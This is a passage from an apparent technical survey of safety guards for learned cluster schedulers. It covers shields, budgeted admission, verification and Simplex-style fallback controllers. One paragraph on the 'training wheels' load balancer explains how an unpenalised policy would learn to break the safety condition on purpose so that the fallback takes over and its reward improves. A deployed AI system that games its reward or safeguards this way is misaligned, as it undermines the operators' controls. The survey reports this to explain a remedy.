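4. No finished step ends later than the reference schedule's start time for an unfinished step that needs its output.

If these conditions hold, the system can follow the proposal up to the cut and the reference schedule from then on, skipping any steps it has already completed. The chips and inputs for the remaining steps will be available when needed, so those steps will finish at the times in the reference schedule and no hard job will be late. The same reasoning applies to each later proposal, so the guarantee covers the whole run.

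Suppose the reference schedule runs the first step of a hard job on chip 1 from 0 to 4 milliseconds and the second on chip 2 from 6 to 9 milliseconds, with a cut at 5 on both chips. The learned scheduler proposes to serve a soft request on chip 1 first. If the request takes one millisecond, the hard step runs from 1 to 5. It ends later than in the reference schedule but still by the cut, so the guard accepts the proposal. If the request takes two milliseconds, the hard step ends at 6, after the cut, and the guard rejects the proposal even though the second step could still start on time.

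The guard raises some false alarms of this kind because an exact test would take too long. Work can fail to fit even when the chips have enough combined time for it. For example, three steps of 6 milliseconds each need 18 milliseconds, and two chips have 20 milliseconds between them in a 10-millisecond period, but each chip has room for only one step.

After a rejection, the system drops all the soft work in the proposal and follows the reference schedule for that stretch. It also reserves the full worst-case time for each hard step, even if the step finishes early. Frequent rejections would therefore leave much less time for soft requests.

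In simulations with six chips and a soft request every 10 milliseconds on average, the learned scheduler with its guard on met every hard deadline and 81.4% of soft deadlines. The next best scheduler behind the same guard met 59.5% of soft deadlines. With the guard off, the learned scheduler still met 81.4% of soft deadlines but only 99.8% of hard ones. The guard therefore had almost no effect on soft deadlines and prevented a miss on roughly one hard deadline in 500. Without it, a hard job that runs 20 times a second would miss a deadline about every 25 seconds.

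The paper calls the learned scheduler's fallback rate "very low" and shows it in a chart, but gives no number in the text. The low rate comes partly from training, because the policy's input identifies the hard jobs and the reward heavily penalises missing their deadlines. Without the guard, most of the other schedulers missed many hard deadlines. The same guard can therefore intervene more often with one policy than with another.

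The guarantee holds for any policy, but only if the worst-case times are right. The method would be hard to extend to a general-purpose cluster, where jobs arrive without notice and a database query may have no reliable upper limit on its running time. It would best suit a cluster that runs the same critical jobs on a fixed timetable and fills the gaps with less urgent work.

### A budget for harmful admissions

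Sometimes nobody can tell whether an action is harmful until after the cluster has carried it out. *Budgeted Admission from Timestamped Capacity Records in Shared Clusters* (Bond and Khilji, 2026) presents a guard that limits how often such actions go wrong. In its setting, a program uses a possibly outdated record of free capacity to decide whether to offer a job to a shared cluster. An admission is harmful if the capacity was actually unavailable. The operator chooses $\varepsilon$, the largest acceptable number of harmful admissions as a share of all decisions.

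The guard keeps a charged count, $W_t$, which is the number of earlier admissions that turned out to be harmful plus the number whose outcome is still unknown. It thus treats every unresolved admission as a failure until it learns otherwise. When the policy proposes to admit a job at decision $t$, the guard allows it only if

$$W_t + 1 \le \lfloor \varepsilon t \rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The right-hand side is the allowance at decision $t$. Under this rule, the true number of harmful admissions never exceeds the allowance, and the proof takes four steps:

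1. Before the first decision there are no admissions, so the charged count is zero and cannot exceed the allowance.
2. Suppose the charged count is within the allowance before some later decision. If the guard refuses the job, the count stays the same. If it admits the job, the count rises by one, and the rule permits this only if the new count is still within the allowance.
3. Every harmful admission so far is either confirmed or unresolved, and the charged count includes both. The true number of harmful admissions is therefore no larger than the charged count, so it is within the allowance too.
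4. Before the next decision, some outcomes may arrive. A good outcome lowers the charged count by one, and a bad one leaves it unchanged. The allowance never falls as $t$ grows. The charged count is therefore still within the allowance at the next decision, and the argument repeats from step 2.

The proof holds for any load, policy or order of outcomes, so it applies to a learned scheduler as well as to the simpler admission rules in the paper. It requires truthful reports, but if an outcome never arrives, the charge remains. Bond and Khilji also proved that no looser guard with the same information is safe. If the charged count plus one exceeds the allowance, the unresolved admissions and the new one might all turn out to be harmful, and the total would then exceed the limit.

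The drawback is a slow start. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the allowance is zero through decision 99, so the guard refuses every job, however safe. At one decision a minute, the cluster would admit nothing for more than an hour and a half. At decision 100 the allowance becomes 1, and the guard can admit one job. While that job's outcome is unknown, the guard refuses all others. If the outcome is good, the guard removes the charge and can admit another job at once. If it is bad, the guard can't admit another until decision 200.

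Slow feedback also limits admissions later. At decision 1,000 the allowance is 10, so even if no admission has been harmful, the guard can have only 10 unresolved admissions at a time. If each outcome takes 50 decisions to arrive, the guard can admit a job at only about one decision in five. By decision 5,000 the allowance is 50, and the guard can admit a job at every decision as long as the outcomes remain good.

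The guard limits the total number of harmful admissions since the start, not the recent rate, so a long run of good outcomes builds up a large allowance. After 10,000 decisions without harm, the allowance is 100, and a policy that suddenly fails could make 100 harmful admissions in a row. Restarting the count regularly would limit this build-up, but each restart would bring back the 100-decision wait. The limit is also a share of all decisions, including refusals, so a policy that admits one job in every hundred decisions could stay within a 1% budget even if every admission were harmful.

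Bond and Khilji tested their software on a development cluster with a single machine. They used $\varepsilon = 0.10$, which keeps the allowance at zero until decision 10, but each of the 16 set-ups made only four decisions. The guard therefore had no allowance in any of its 32 decisions, and the guarded runs created no jobs. The unguarded runs created 26 jobs, of which 12 finished, and there was no capacity for the other 14. The researchers acknowledge that this checked their record-keeping but never tested the guard on an admitted job. The case for the guard rests on the proof, and there is no measurement of how much useful work the guard would turn away.

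A learned scheduler would also need a clear definition of a harmful outcome. In the test, a job either ran or found no capacity, so each outcome could be traced to one admission. If a queue becomes too long ten minutes after a hundred admissions, it is much harder to decide which of them to count the delay against.

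## Shields computed from a model of the cluster

Computing a shield from a model establishes beforehand where each action could lead, so nobody has to trace harm back to a single action. The model lists the states that could follow each action in each state of the cluster. A program uses this model and the operator's safety condition to list the permitted actions for every state. The computation doesn't involve the policy, so the same lists work for any neural network.

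The method comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015 for systems that must respond continuously to outside events, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted them to reinforcement learning in 2018. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, researchers first applied shields to computer games and only recently to robots and self-driving cars. Most tests still use small simulated worlds rather than clusters.

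### From a safety rule to a list of permitted actions

Suppose at most three urgent jobs may wait. At each step, the scheduler either serves two of them or runs a batch task. Then up to two new urgent jobs arrive. The reward comes from batch tasks, so training encourages the policy to delay urgent jobs.

Shield synthesis, the computation of a shield, treats this as a game. The scheduler chooses an action, and then an opponent chooses the number of arrivals, always picking the worst. The program works backwards from failure:

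1. It marks the unsafe states, which are those with four or more jobs waiting.
2. It looks for states in which every action gives the opponent a way into a marked state, and marks those as dangerous. If the scheduler serves, the queue is at most three afterwards when it starts at three, and at most two when it starts lower. Serving therefore always avoids the marked states, and the program marks nothing new.
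3. It repeats the search until a round adds no states. The states left over are safe, and here they are the queues of zero to three jobs.
4. In each safe state, it permits the actions that lead to another safe state whatever the opponent does. Serving always qualifies. The batch task can add two jobs to the queue, so it qualifies only when zero or one is waiting.

The shield therefore blocks the batch task when two or more urgent jobs are waiting. In symbols, if $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ is the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$, the safe states form the largest set $W$ that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

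$$\text{for every } s \in W \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W$$

The shield permits exactly the actions with $\mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W$. A scheduler that starts in $W$ stays there and always has a permitted action, so it can never break the rule. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model, but the model may be very large.

If three jobs can arrive at once, no state is safe and the shield can guarantee nothing. From a queue of three, serving leaves one job, and three arrivals make four, so the program marks three as dangerous in the first round. From any shorter queue, serving leaves none, and three arrivals bring the queue to three, so the program marks all the shorter queues in the second round. A higher limit on the queue would not help, because an opponent who sends three jobs per step against a scheduler that serves two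 will eventually exceed any limit.

A better description of the arrivals would help. Suppose the operator knows that no more than four urgent jobs arrive in any two consecutive steps, so at most one can arrive in the step after a burst of three. The model then has to record the number of arrivals in the latest step as well as the queue. With this extra information, safe states exist again, but the shield permits the batch task only when no urgent job is waiting.

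### Before the choice or after it

In pre-shielding, the shield offers the policy only the permitted actions before it chooses. This uses an action mask, like the one that removes impossible placements, so the learning algorithm must accept masks. In post-shielding, the shield sits between the policy and the cluster and replaces any chosen action that the list forbids, which works with any learning algorithm.

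A pre-shield and a post-shield can lead to different behaviour even when they forbid the same actions. Suppose a policy gives a probability of 0.6 to running the batch task, 0.3 to serving the two oldest jobs and 0.1 to serving the two shortest, and the shield forbids the batch task. A pre-shield rescales the other two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. A post-shield that always substitutes serving the shortest jobs changes them to 0.3 and 0.7, which reverses the policy's ranking. A post-shield could instead substitute the permitted action that the policy ranks highest. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) leaves this choice to the user.

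Replacement also complicates training. The policy might propose a batch task, which the post-shield replaces with serving two jobs. If the program credits the resulting reward to the batch task, the policy learns to associate forbidden actions with reward. Crediting the reward to the action that the cluster carried out prevents this.

Neither method permits any action once the cluster is outside the safe states, for example because the model was wrong and four jobs are already waiting. Pranger and Könighofer's software then allows only the lowest-risk actions, which here means serving.

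### Allowing some risk

The worst case may be so rare that preparing for it wastes capacity. A probabilistic shield uses the likelihood of each outcome. Let $p(s,a) = 1 - \rho_h(s,a)$ be the probability of staying safe over the next $h$ steps, given the safest possible behaviour after action $a$. The shield allows the action if

$$p(s,a) \ge \delta \cdot \max_{a'} p(s,a')$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, describe both this relative threshold and an absolute one. The relative threshold always leaves at least one action, because the safest action passes by definition.

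Suppose one urgent job arrives in a step with probability 0.25, two with probability 0.05 and none otherwise, and $\delta = 0.9$. The table shows whether a shield that looks one step ahead allows the batch task in each state. Serving stays safe with probability 1 in all four states, so the shield allows the batch task only where it stays safe with probability at least 0.9.

| Urgent jobs waiting | Possible queue after batch task | Strict shield | Probability of staying safe | Probabilistic shield |
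|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | Allows | 1.00 | Allows |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | Allows | 1.00 | Allows |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | Blocks | 0.95 | Allows |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | Blocks | 0.70 | Blocks |

With two jobs waiting, only a double arrival breaks the limit. With three waiting, any arrival does.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) uses the same symbol for a different rule, the "δ-shield", which compares risks instead of chances of staying safe. It allows an action if $\delta$ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk available. With $\delta = 0.5$ and a safest action that carries a 2% risk, it allows risks of up to 4%. But if some action carries no risk, it allows only riskless actions, whatever positive value $\delta$ has. In the urgent-job example, it would therefore block the batch task with two jobs waiting, just as the strict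 shield does. The rule is flexible only when every available action carries some risk, as is often the case in Pac-Man, one of the two settings in which Jansen and colleagues tested it.

A looser shield doesn't always let the policy do more useful work. Suppose the policy runs the batch task whenever the shield allows it. In the long run, it does so in 82.5% of steps under both the strict and the probabilistic shield. An average of 0.35 urgent jobs arrive per step, and under either shield the scheduler serves them only when it can clear two at once, so it has to serve in 17.5% of steps. The queue never exceeds three under the strict shield, but it does in 2.5% of steps under the probabilistic one. The looser, probabilistic shield would help only if the timing of batch tasks mattered, for instance because they had their own deadlines.

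In other settings, accepting a little risk allows much better options. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a simulation in which a delivery drone flies between buildings and the wind may push it off course. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps let the drone take a route between the buildings. It learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with a zero-risk shield, which forced it to go around.

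### Keeping the total risk within a limit

Operators usually care about the risk over a day rather than the risk of one decision. Risks that are acceptable individually can together exceed the limit, as in the earlier example of a 6% risk taken four times.

A strict shield ensures that no policy it shields ever breaks the rule, and it never interferes with a policy that already obeys the rule. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the operator accepts a risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models for which no shield has both properties.

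Their proof needs only five states, and it translates easily to a cluster. Suppose that each morning a surge hits either service A or service B, with equal probability. The policy can respond to each surge safely or in a harmful way that is certain to break the safety condition, and the operator accepts up to a 50% chance of a breach. A policy that responds harmfully to only one of the two surges is therefore acceptable, but one that responds harmfully to both is not, because it breaks the condition every day. When A surges and the policy proposes the harmful response, the shield has no record of what the policy would have done if B had surged. If the shield allows the harmful response to both surges, it fails to stop the unacceptable policy. If it blocks the harmful response to either surge, it interferes with an acceptable policy.

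Heck and colleagues therefore designed shields that keep the total risk within the limit but sometimes block an acceptable policy. One starts as a strict shield and records the proposals it blocks. After each run, a program adds a recorded proposal to the permitted list if even the worst policy the new list allows would stay within the limit. Proposals added early can use up the risk allowance for later ones.

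In the test closest to computer scheduling, a device with 797 possible states had to serve as many requests as possible before its battery ran out. The risk limit was 5%. Without a shield, a policy trained only for reward had a 47.9% risk. The strict shield reduced this to zero and accepted 77.1% of the policy's proposals. A version of the δ-shield that uses the difference between risks instead of their ratio accepted every proposal, so the risk stayed at 47.9%. The new shield held the risk to 4.7% and accepted 83.9% of proposals. In another test with the same limit, in which a robot crossed a slippery corridor, the new shield did no better than the strict one, and both accepted only 2% of the proposals of a policy trained for reward.

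The new shield was fast enough for most scheduling. On the battery problem, it handled about 1,600 decisions per second, including the simulation, far more than a scheduler like Decima makes. The guarantee is a harder problem, because it covers separate runs that begin from a fixed state. Heck and colleagues showed that extending the permitted list in the middle of a run can admit unsafe policies. A cluster runs continuously, so an operator would have to divide its operation into periods, such as days, and set a limit for each. A single limit for all time would not work, because if a small risk keeps recurring, a failure eventually becomes nearly certain.

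### Probabilities estimated from data

The example gave the arrival probabilities, but on a cluster someone has to estimate them from a log. If the true probability of a double arrival is 5% at each step, a log of ten steps has a 60% chance of containing none. A shield that uses the observed frequency would then treat the batch task with two jobs waiting as free of risk.

A robust shield uses a range of probabilities and assumes the worst value in that range. After ten steps without a double arrival, the standard 95% interval for the probability of a double arrival extends up to 31%, so the shield blocks the batch task. After 100 steps with five double arrivals, the interval extends to 11.3%. The worst-case chance of staying safe is then 88.7%, still below the required 90%. After 1,000 steps with 50 double arrivals, the upper end is about 6.5% and the shield allows the task. This protection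 causes needless blocking while the data accumulate.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested such shields in simulations of media streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and set the overall confidence at 95%. Shields that relied on observed frequencies often missed the safety target when the number of samples was small or moderate, even though the policies trained with them earned high rewards. The robust shields met the target at every sample size for which they existed. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the uncertainty at the smallest sample sizes was too great for any robust shield to meet the target. With more data, the rewards earned with robust shields approached those earned with a shield that used the true probabilities.

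No amount of data can show that an event is impossible. After 100,000 steps without a triple arrival, the interval still extends to about 0.004%, and in the strict version of the example, no state is safe if a triple arrival is possible at all. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues handle this by assuming either that the possible transitions are known or that each one has at least some minimum probability. Either assumption would need its own justification on a cluster.

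Their method also requires a simulator, or earlier data, for every action in every state. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the transition probabilities while the policy trains and recompute the shield every 1,000 runs. They still assume it is known which transitions are possible. They tested the method in five small simulated environments, repeating each experiment 100 times.

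In one environment, a vehicle collects rewards near a gravity well and must not crash into it. Without a shield, the trained policy earned 30.35 points and crashed in 99.2% of runs. A shield that used the true probabilities reduced crashes to 4.5% and the reward to 19.86. With the adaptive shield, the crash rate was similar, about 4%, but the reward was only 8.27. Most of the difference between those last two rewards arose because the adaptive shield did not have the true probabilities.

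How far the shield looks ahead mattered just as much. In an environment with two roads, one safe and the other more rewarding but risky at each of its 100 steps, shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead let the policy choose the risky road, and 40.1% of runs ended badly. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, none did, while the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. Near the gravity well, the change was gradual:

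| Steps of look-ahead | Reward | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

For a cluster, this suggests a look-ahead at least as long as the delay between a decision and its harm, which may be minutes.

A cautious shield can also keep the policy from better options. In an aircraft simulation, the policy found a mediocre route early and used it often, which narrowed the estimates for that route. Better routes looked more dangerous only because the shield had less data on them, so it kept the policy on the mediocre one, and 8.3% of runs remained unsafe. To find such alternatives, Brorholt and colleagues let the policy take a random action in 5% of training steps, regardless of the shield. On a live cluster, those actions would affect people's jobs.

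An adaptive shield can also start from a proof that holds for many possible models. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a train that must stop before a certain point. At speed $v$, the train needs $v^2/2b$ to stop, where $b$ is the braking rate that the operator can guarantee. At 20 metres per second and a guaranteed rate of 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 400 metres. If measurements later establish a rate of 0.8, the distance falls to 250 metres and the shield lets the train accelerate for longer. An expert uses software that checks each step to prove once that the rule is safe for every valid bound on the braking rate. During operation, the program only has to tighten the bound, which never makes a safe state unsafe.

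A cluster shield might similarly begin with a pessimistic estimate of how long new replicas take to start and lower it as measurements arrive. The guarantee would still hold only with high probability, because measurements contain errors. Feng and colleagues' method also needs a description of how large those errors can be.

### Simulated runs instead of a proof

*Scheduling Distributed Flexible Assembly Lines using Safe Reinforcement Learning with Soft Shielding* describes the nearest thing to a shield for a learned job scheduler. Before each decision in a simulated factory, the program plays out the rest of the schedule 1,200 times. Each simulated run counts as $+1$ if every job finishes on time and $-1$ if any job is late. The program then scores each action $a$ mainly by

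$$\frac{0.95}{n(a)+1}\sum_{k=1}^{n(a)} u_k$$

where $n(a)$ is the number of runs that began with that action and $u_k$ is the result of run $k$. Two smaller terms reflect the policy's own preference and its estimate of future reward. The scheduler takes the action with the highest score.

In all five test problems, lateness fell, by 19% to 73%, but the time assembly lines lost switching between products rose, by 3% to 42%. In the problem with 151 jobs, lateness fell by 59% and switching time rose by 42%. These figures compare the best of five runs for each method, so they don't show how much the results varied between runs.

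The method doesn't block any actions, so if every action is likely to cause a delay, the scheduler still takes the one with the highest score. The formula can also rank a risky action above a safe one. Suppose the policy strongly prefers action A, which starts 1,000 of the simulated runs and leads to delays in 200 of them. Its score from the main term is about 0.57. Action B starts a single run, which goes well, and scores 0.475. The scheduler would probably choose A, because one good run is weak evidence and the formula gives it little weight. That may be sensible, but it means the method favors safe actions statistically without guaranteeing that the scheduler will choose them.

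### Large clusters, late readings and wrong models

The most obvious objection to shields is that a model of the cluster has too many states. A hundred machines that can each hold between zero and ten jobs have $11^{100}$ possible states, or about $10^{104}$, while current methods can handle billions. The usual solution is to leave out of the model everything that doesn't affect the safety condition. Enforcing a limit on the length of one service's queue, for example, may not require knowing the state of every machine or the identity of each job. In Jansen and colleagues' experiments, the safety-relevant part of the model was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the whole.

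A smaller model still has to include delays. For a service with a queue limit of 450 requests, up to ten running replicas and a start-up time of 30 seconds, the model could describe the queue in ten levels and record whether a replica began to start in each of the last 30 seconds. If at most one replica starts per second, this gives $10 \times 11 \times 2^{30}$ states, or about 118 billion. With five-second steps, the last factor falls to $2^6$ and the model has only 7,040 states. But the coarser model must round every quantity pessimistically to remain safe, so the shield will block some harmless actions.

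Online shielding avoids computing the whole table. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield that uses the time between decisions to analyse only the states the system could reach soon, so that the permitted actions are ready when it reaches one of them. The shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise calculates risk over a fixed number of steps. As the 2022 survey of runtime enforcement points out, the analysis has no guaranteed maximum running time, so it suits systems that can wait. A cluster can often hold a job for a second without harm, but each delayed decision leaves machines idle, and many decisions come at once during overload.

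Better software makes shields easier to try but doesn't remove the limit on size. Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy lets a user build a shield and attach it to a standard training program with a few lines of Python. In their test on slippery ground beside lava, the shielded policies had only a few accidents, while the unshielded policy reached a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training. TempestPy writes the model automatically for their grid worlds, but for anything else the user has to write the model and a function that translates each observation into one of its states. TempestPy also lists every state individually, which restricts it to small problems.

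That translation becomes harder when observations arrive late. Suppose the scheduler in the urgent-job example receives the length of the queue one step late. Whatever the reading, two jobs may have arrived since, so at least two may be waiting now. The strict shield would therefore have to block the batch task every time. A probabilistic shield works better. If the last reading showed an empty queue and the scheduler has been serving since, the batch task breaks the limit only if two jobs arrived in the last step and two more arrive in the next, which has a probability of 0.25%.

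*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats such cases as partial observability, meaning that the scheduler cannot determine the true state. Exact solutions are then very hard or impossible to compute, so a practical shield is conservative and permits only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations. The example shows how much this can restrict the scheduler.

The most serious objection is that the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If a shield allows for two arrivals, its guarantee doesn't cover the case where three arrive. Overload also violates assumptions that hold in normal operation. For instance, a model that treats arrivals as independent of the queue leaves out the requests that clients resend when a service is slow. The shield would then underestimate the danger during overload, when protection matters most.

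Robust shields cover errors in the model's probabilities, but not a cause the model omits, such as these repeated requests. A partial remedy is to check the model's assumptions during operation. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer that enforces a proven strategy and detects when the environment stops behaving as the proof assumed. In the urgent-job example, any step with three arrivals would show that the proof no longer applies, and the operator could hand control to a fallback scheduler. This check detects a violation only after it happens, so it limits the damage only if the cluster can survive the first one.

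### Verifying the network before deployment

An operator could try to prove beforehand that the policy never takes a forbidden action, instead of correcting it at runtime. Neural-network verification checks a statement such as "the network prefers serving whenever two or more urgent jobs are waiting" for all possible inputs, while ordinary testing covers only the inputs that someone tries.

Suppose a tiny network runs the batch task when the following number is positive and serves otherwise:

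$$d(n) = 1 - \max(0,\ n - 0.5)$$

For every $n \ge 2$, the term $n - 0.5$ is positive, so $d(n) = 1.5 - n$, which is at most $-0.5$. The network therefore always serves when it should, and no shield would have to intervene.

This network has a single unit of the form $\max(0, \cdot)$, whose output is either zero or positive. A network with $k$ such units can have up to $2^k$ combinations of these cases. Verification programs rule out many combinations at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Decima is small for a neural network, but it applies the same parameters to every stage of every job, so a proof for one set of jobs doesn't automatically cover a larger set.

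Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. The rule about two or more waiting jobs came from the shield computation. Without that computation, an engineer would know only that the queue must never exceed three. A statement about the network alone can't express this requirement, because the queue also depends on arrivals. Proving it requires a model of the cluster, which has all the weaknesses of a shield's model.

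Pranger and Könighofer mention two tools, COOL-MC and MoGym, that verify a trained policy inside a formal model. Because the policy is fixed, the tool has to examine only the states that the policy can reach. In the urgent-job example, a policy that runs the batch task only when the queue is empty never has more than two jobs waiting, so the tool need not consider a queue of three. A successful proof adds no delay to the scheduler's decisions and overrides none of them. But it applies only to the version of the network that was checked, so the operator needs a new proof after retraining, and it doesn't cover a policy that learns on the live system. A failed proof may reveal a dangerous input, but it doesn't give the scheduler a safe action to take.

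Corsi and colleagues combined verification with shielding in 2024. According to Pranger and Könighofer, the combined method uses verification to find the regions where the policy may be unsafe and activates the shield only there. This saves computation in the other regions, provided the verifier can handle the network.

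## Switching to a simple scheduler when the cluster enters an unsafe state

To use a fallback switch, the operator needs only a safety condition that a program can check and a simple scheduler that can restore that condition when the cluster violates it. The operator does not have to list every state the cluster could reach.

### The Simplex architecture

The design comes from industrial control. In the 1990s, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to let factories and defence systems upgrade their software while it was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that turned down an improvement already demonstrated in a pilot plant, because the last change to the control program had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

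The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but untrusted controller with a simple, trusted one and switches between them. It is meant to handle faults introduced by upgrades, which the usual protection of running several copies of a program and taking a majority vote does not. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote the new, and if they upgrade a majority, a bug in the new version makes the system fail. To demonstrate Simplex, Sha and colleagues had a computer balance an upright pole and invited audience members to put bugs in its software. They reported that such changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

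*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a 2008 position paper by Sha, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast one. They run the fast program under a time limit and let it reorder the items but not change, add or remove any. A quick check then shows whether the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the result is always correct. Crenshaw (2008) treats Simplex as a general way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

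In the sorting example, the slow program still has all the original items, so the fast program's failure only causes a delay. A fallback scheduler, however, has to start from the queues and placements that the policy leaves behind. Aircraft have the same problem. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a complex main flight controller and a simpler one based on the well-understood control laws of the 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

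### Which states the fallback can recover from

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define those conditions precisely. Let $\pi_F(s)$ be the fallback's action in state $s$, and let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows action $a$. The recoverable region $R$ is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s, \pi_F(s)) \in R$$

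The switch must reject the policy's action $a$ and hand over control whenever $f(s,a)$ lies outside $R$. The recoverable region is usually smaller than a strict shield's set of safe states, because the fallback scheduler itself must be able to avoid harm, whereas a strict shield only requires that some safe sequence of actions exists. However, engineers only have to analyse one simple scheduler. Similarly, in the certified reference schedule for neural-network inference, the guard accepts a proposal only if the reference schedule can take over afterwards.

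The service in the earlier example can tolerate a queue of 450 requests and needs 30 seconds to start a new replica. If the policy has left it short of capacity by 10 requests a second, the queue will grow by 300 before a replica is ready, even if the fallback orders one at once. The service can therefore recover only if at most 150 requests are waiting when the fallback takes over. If the switch checks once a second, it has to act once the queue passes 140, because the queue will grow by another 10 before the next check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as a common technique, in which the recoverable region is shrunk by the furthest the state can move in one time step. With the earlier example's shortfall of 50 requests a second, no queue length would be recoverable, so the switch would have to reject the decision that creates the shortfall.

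The recoverable region is difficult to estimate. Overestimating it is unsafe, and underestimating it takes control from the policy earlier than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this early switching by computing most of the region in advance and letting the switch choose among several fallback controllers. On a mobile robot, the switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The method relies on equations for the robot's motion, but there are no equally reliable equations for a cluster's traffic.

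### Training wheels for a load balancer

In 2019, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues brought the idea to learned schedulers in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, calling it "training wheels". They wanted a policy to keep learning while it served real requests, without its mistakes causing harm. Their example is a load balancer that sends each request to one of ten servers, which hold the same data and have separate queues. It can also hedge, which means sending a duplicate to another server if no answer arrives within a set time. Hedging helps when one server is slow, but every duplicate adds work, and too many can overwhelm the servers.

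For each request, the policy chooses a server and one of seven timeouts. Its reward has the same form as Decima's, a penalty for every unfinished request. The guard adds three parts:

- **The safety condition** is that every queue holds fewer than 100 requests. What really matters is that work arrives no faster than the servers can finish it. That is hard to measure directly, but if it fails, the queues keep growing.
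- **The fallback** sends each new request to the shortest queue and never hedges. Once active, it stays in control until all the queues have drained.
- **The penalty** makes time under the fallback expensive for the policy.

The fallback scheduler does not have to perform well, but it has to recover from any state it inherits. Sending requests to the shortest queue does this as long as the load is below the servers' combined capacity. If work arrives faster than that, no choice of server will drain the queues, and the operator has to add capacity or turn requests away.

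With the penalty, training minimises

$$\sum_i (t_i - t_{i-1})\,(M_i + \beta F_i)$$

where $M_i$ is the number of unfinished requests and $F_i$ is 1 while the fallback is active and 0 otherwise. Mao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 500, so each second under the fallback costs as much as 500 extra unfinished requests.

Without the penalty, the policy would learn to trigger the fallback. An untrained policy acts almost at random and does worse than the fallback. If it leaves 400 requests unfinished on average and the fallback leaves 100, the quickest way to a better reward is to fill one queue to 100 and let the fallback take over. Training would then reinforce the actions that break the safety condition. With $\beta = 500$, each second under the fallback lowers the reward by 600 instead of 100, so the policy gets a better reward by staying in control. Once it no longer triggers the fallback,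 the extra term is zero and the reward depends only on response times.

Phan and colleagues found strong evidence for such a penalty in a simulated pole-balancing task. In one version of training, a program replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and trained the policy only on the replacement. In the other, it penalised the unrecoverable action and ended the run safely. After a million training steps with each of two learning algorithms, the policies trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties never did. Crediting rewards to the action actually carried out, as a post-shield can, keeps the policy from learning that the rejected action earned the reward, but it still doesn't teach the policy which actions are dangerous.

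The load balancer also has to explore again when its workload changes. If the safety condition fails after the fallback has been inactive for 500,000 actions, the program makes the policy's choices more random with each failure, up to a maximum. It then reduces the randomness over about 100,000 actions. Mao and colleagues chose these numbers by hand and doubt that the rule would suit other applications.

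### Three sudden changes of workload

Mao and colleagues tested the guard in a simulation with ten servers of different speeds. While the policy was training, they increased the share of small requests, later doubled the request rate, and finally shuffled the servers' speeds. After each change, the policy soon drove a queue past 100 and the fallback took over. The longest queue stayed below 300 and response times stayed below 100 milliseconds while the policy adapted. In an appendix, however, they write only that response times "rarely" exceeded that limit early in training.

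Without the guard, the policy sent too many duplicates and chose servers badly, and response times began growing without limit within the first 1% of the experiment. The guard was therefore needed for learning as well as for protecting users.

Once it had adapted, the guarded policy also had average and 90th-percentile response times 9.8% lower than the best heuristic's under the original workload and 11.5% lower after the request rate doubled. But the hedging heuristics used only the shortest and longest timeouts available to the policy, 5 and 50 milliseconds. A tuned timeout between them might have narrowed the gap.

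### What the theorem covers

A guard that keeps the policy out of some states might also keep it from the best way of scheduling. Mao and colleagues proved that this does not happen under one condition. They start with a Markov decision process and a set $B$ of forbidden states. In a constrained version of the problem, a system that enters $B$ stays there forever with a reward of minus infinity. If the best policy for the original problem never visits $B$, it is also the best policy for the constrained one. The proof has three steps:

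1. Call a state doomed if it is forbidden, or if every action in it carries some chance of leading to a doomed state. In the constrained problem, every doomed state has a value of minus infinity.
2. The original best policy never enters a doomed state from a state that is not doomed. From those other states, its expected reward is therefore the same in both problems.
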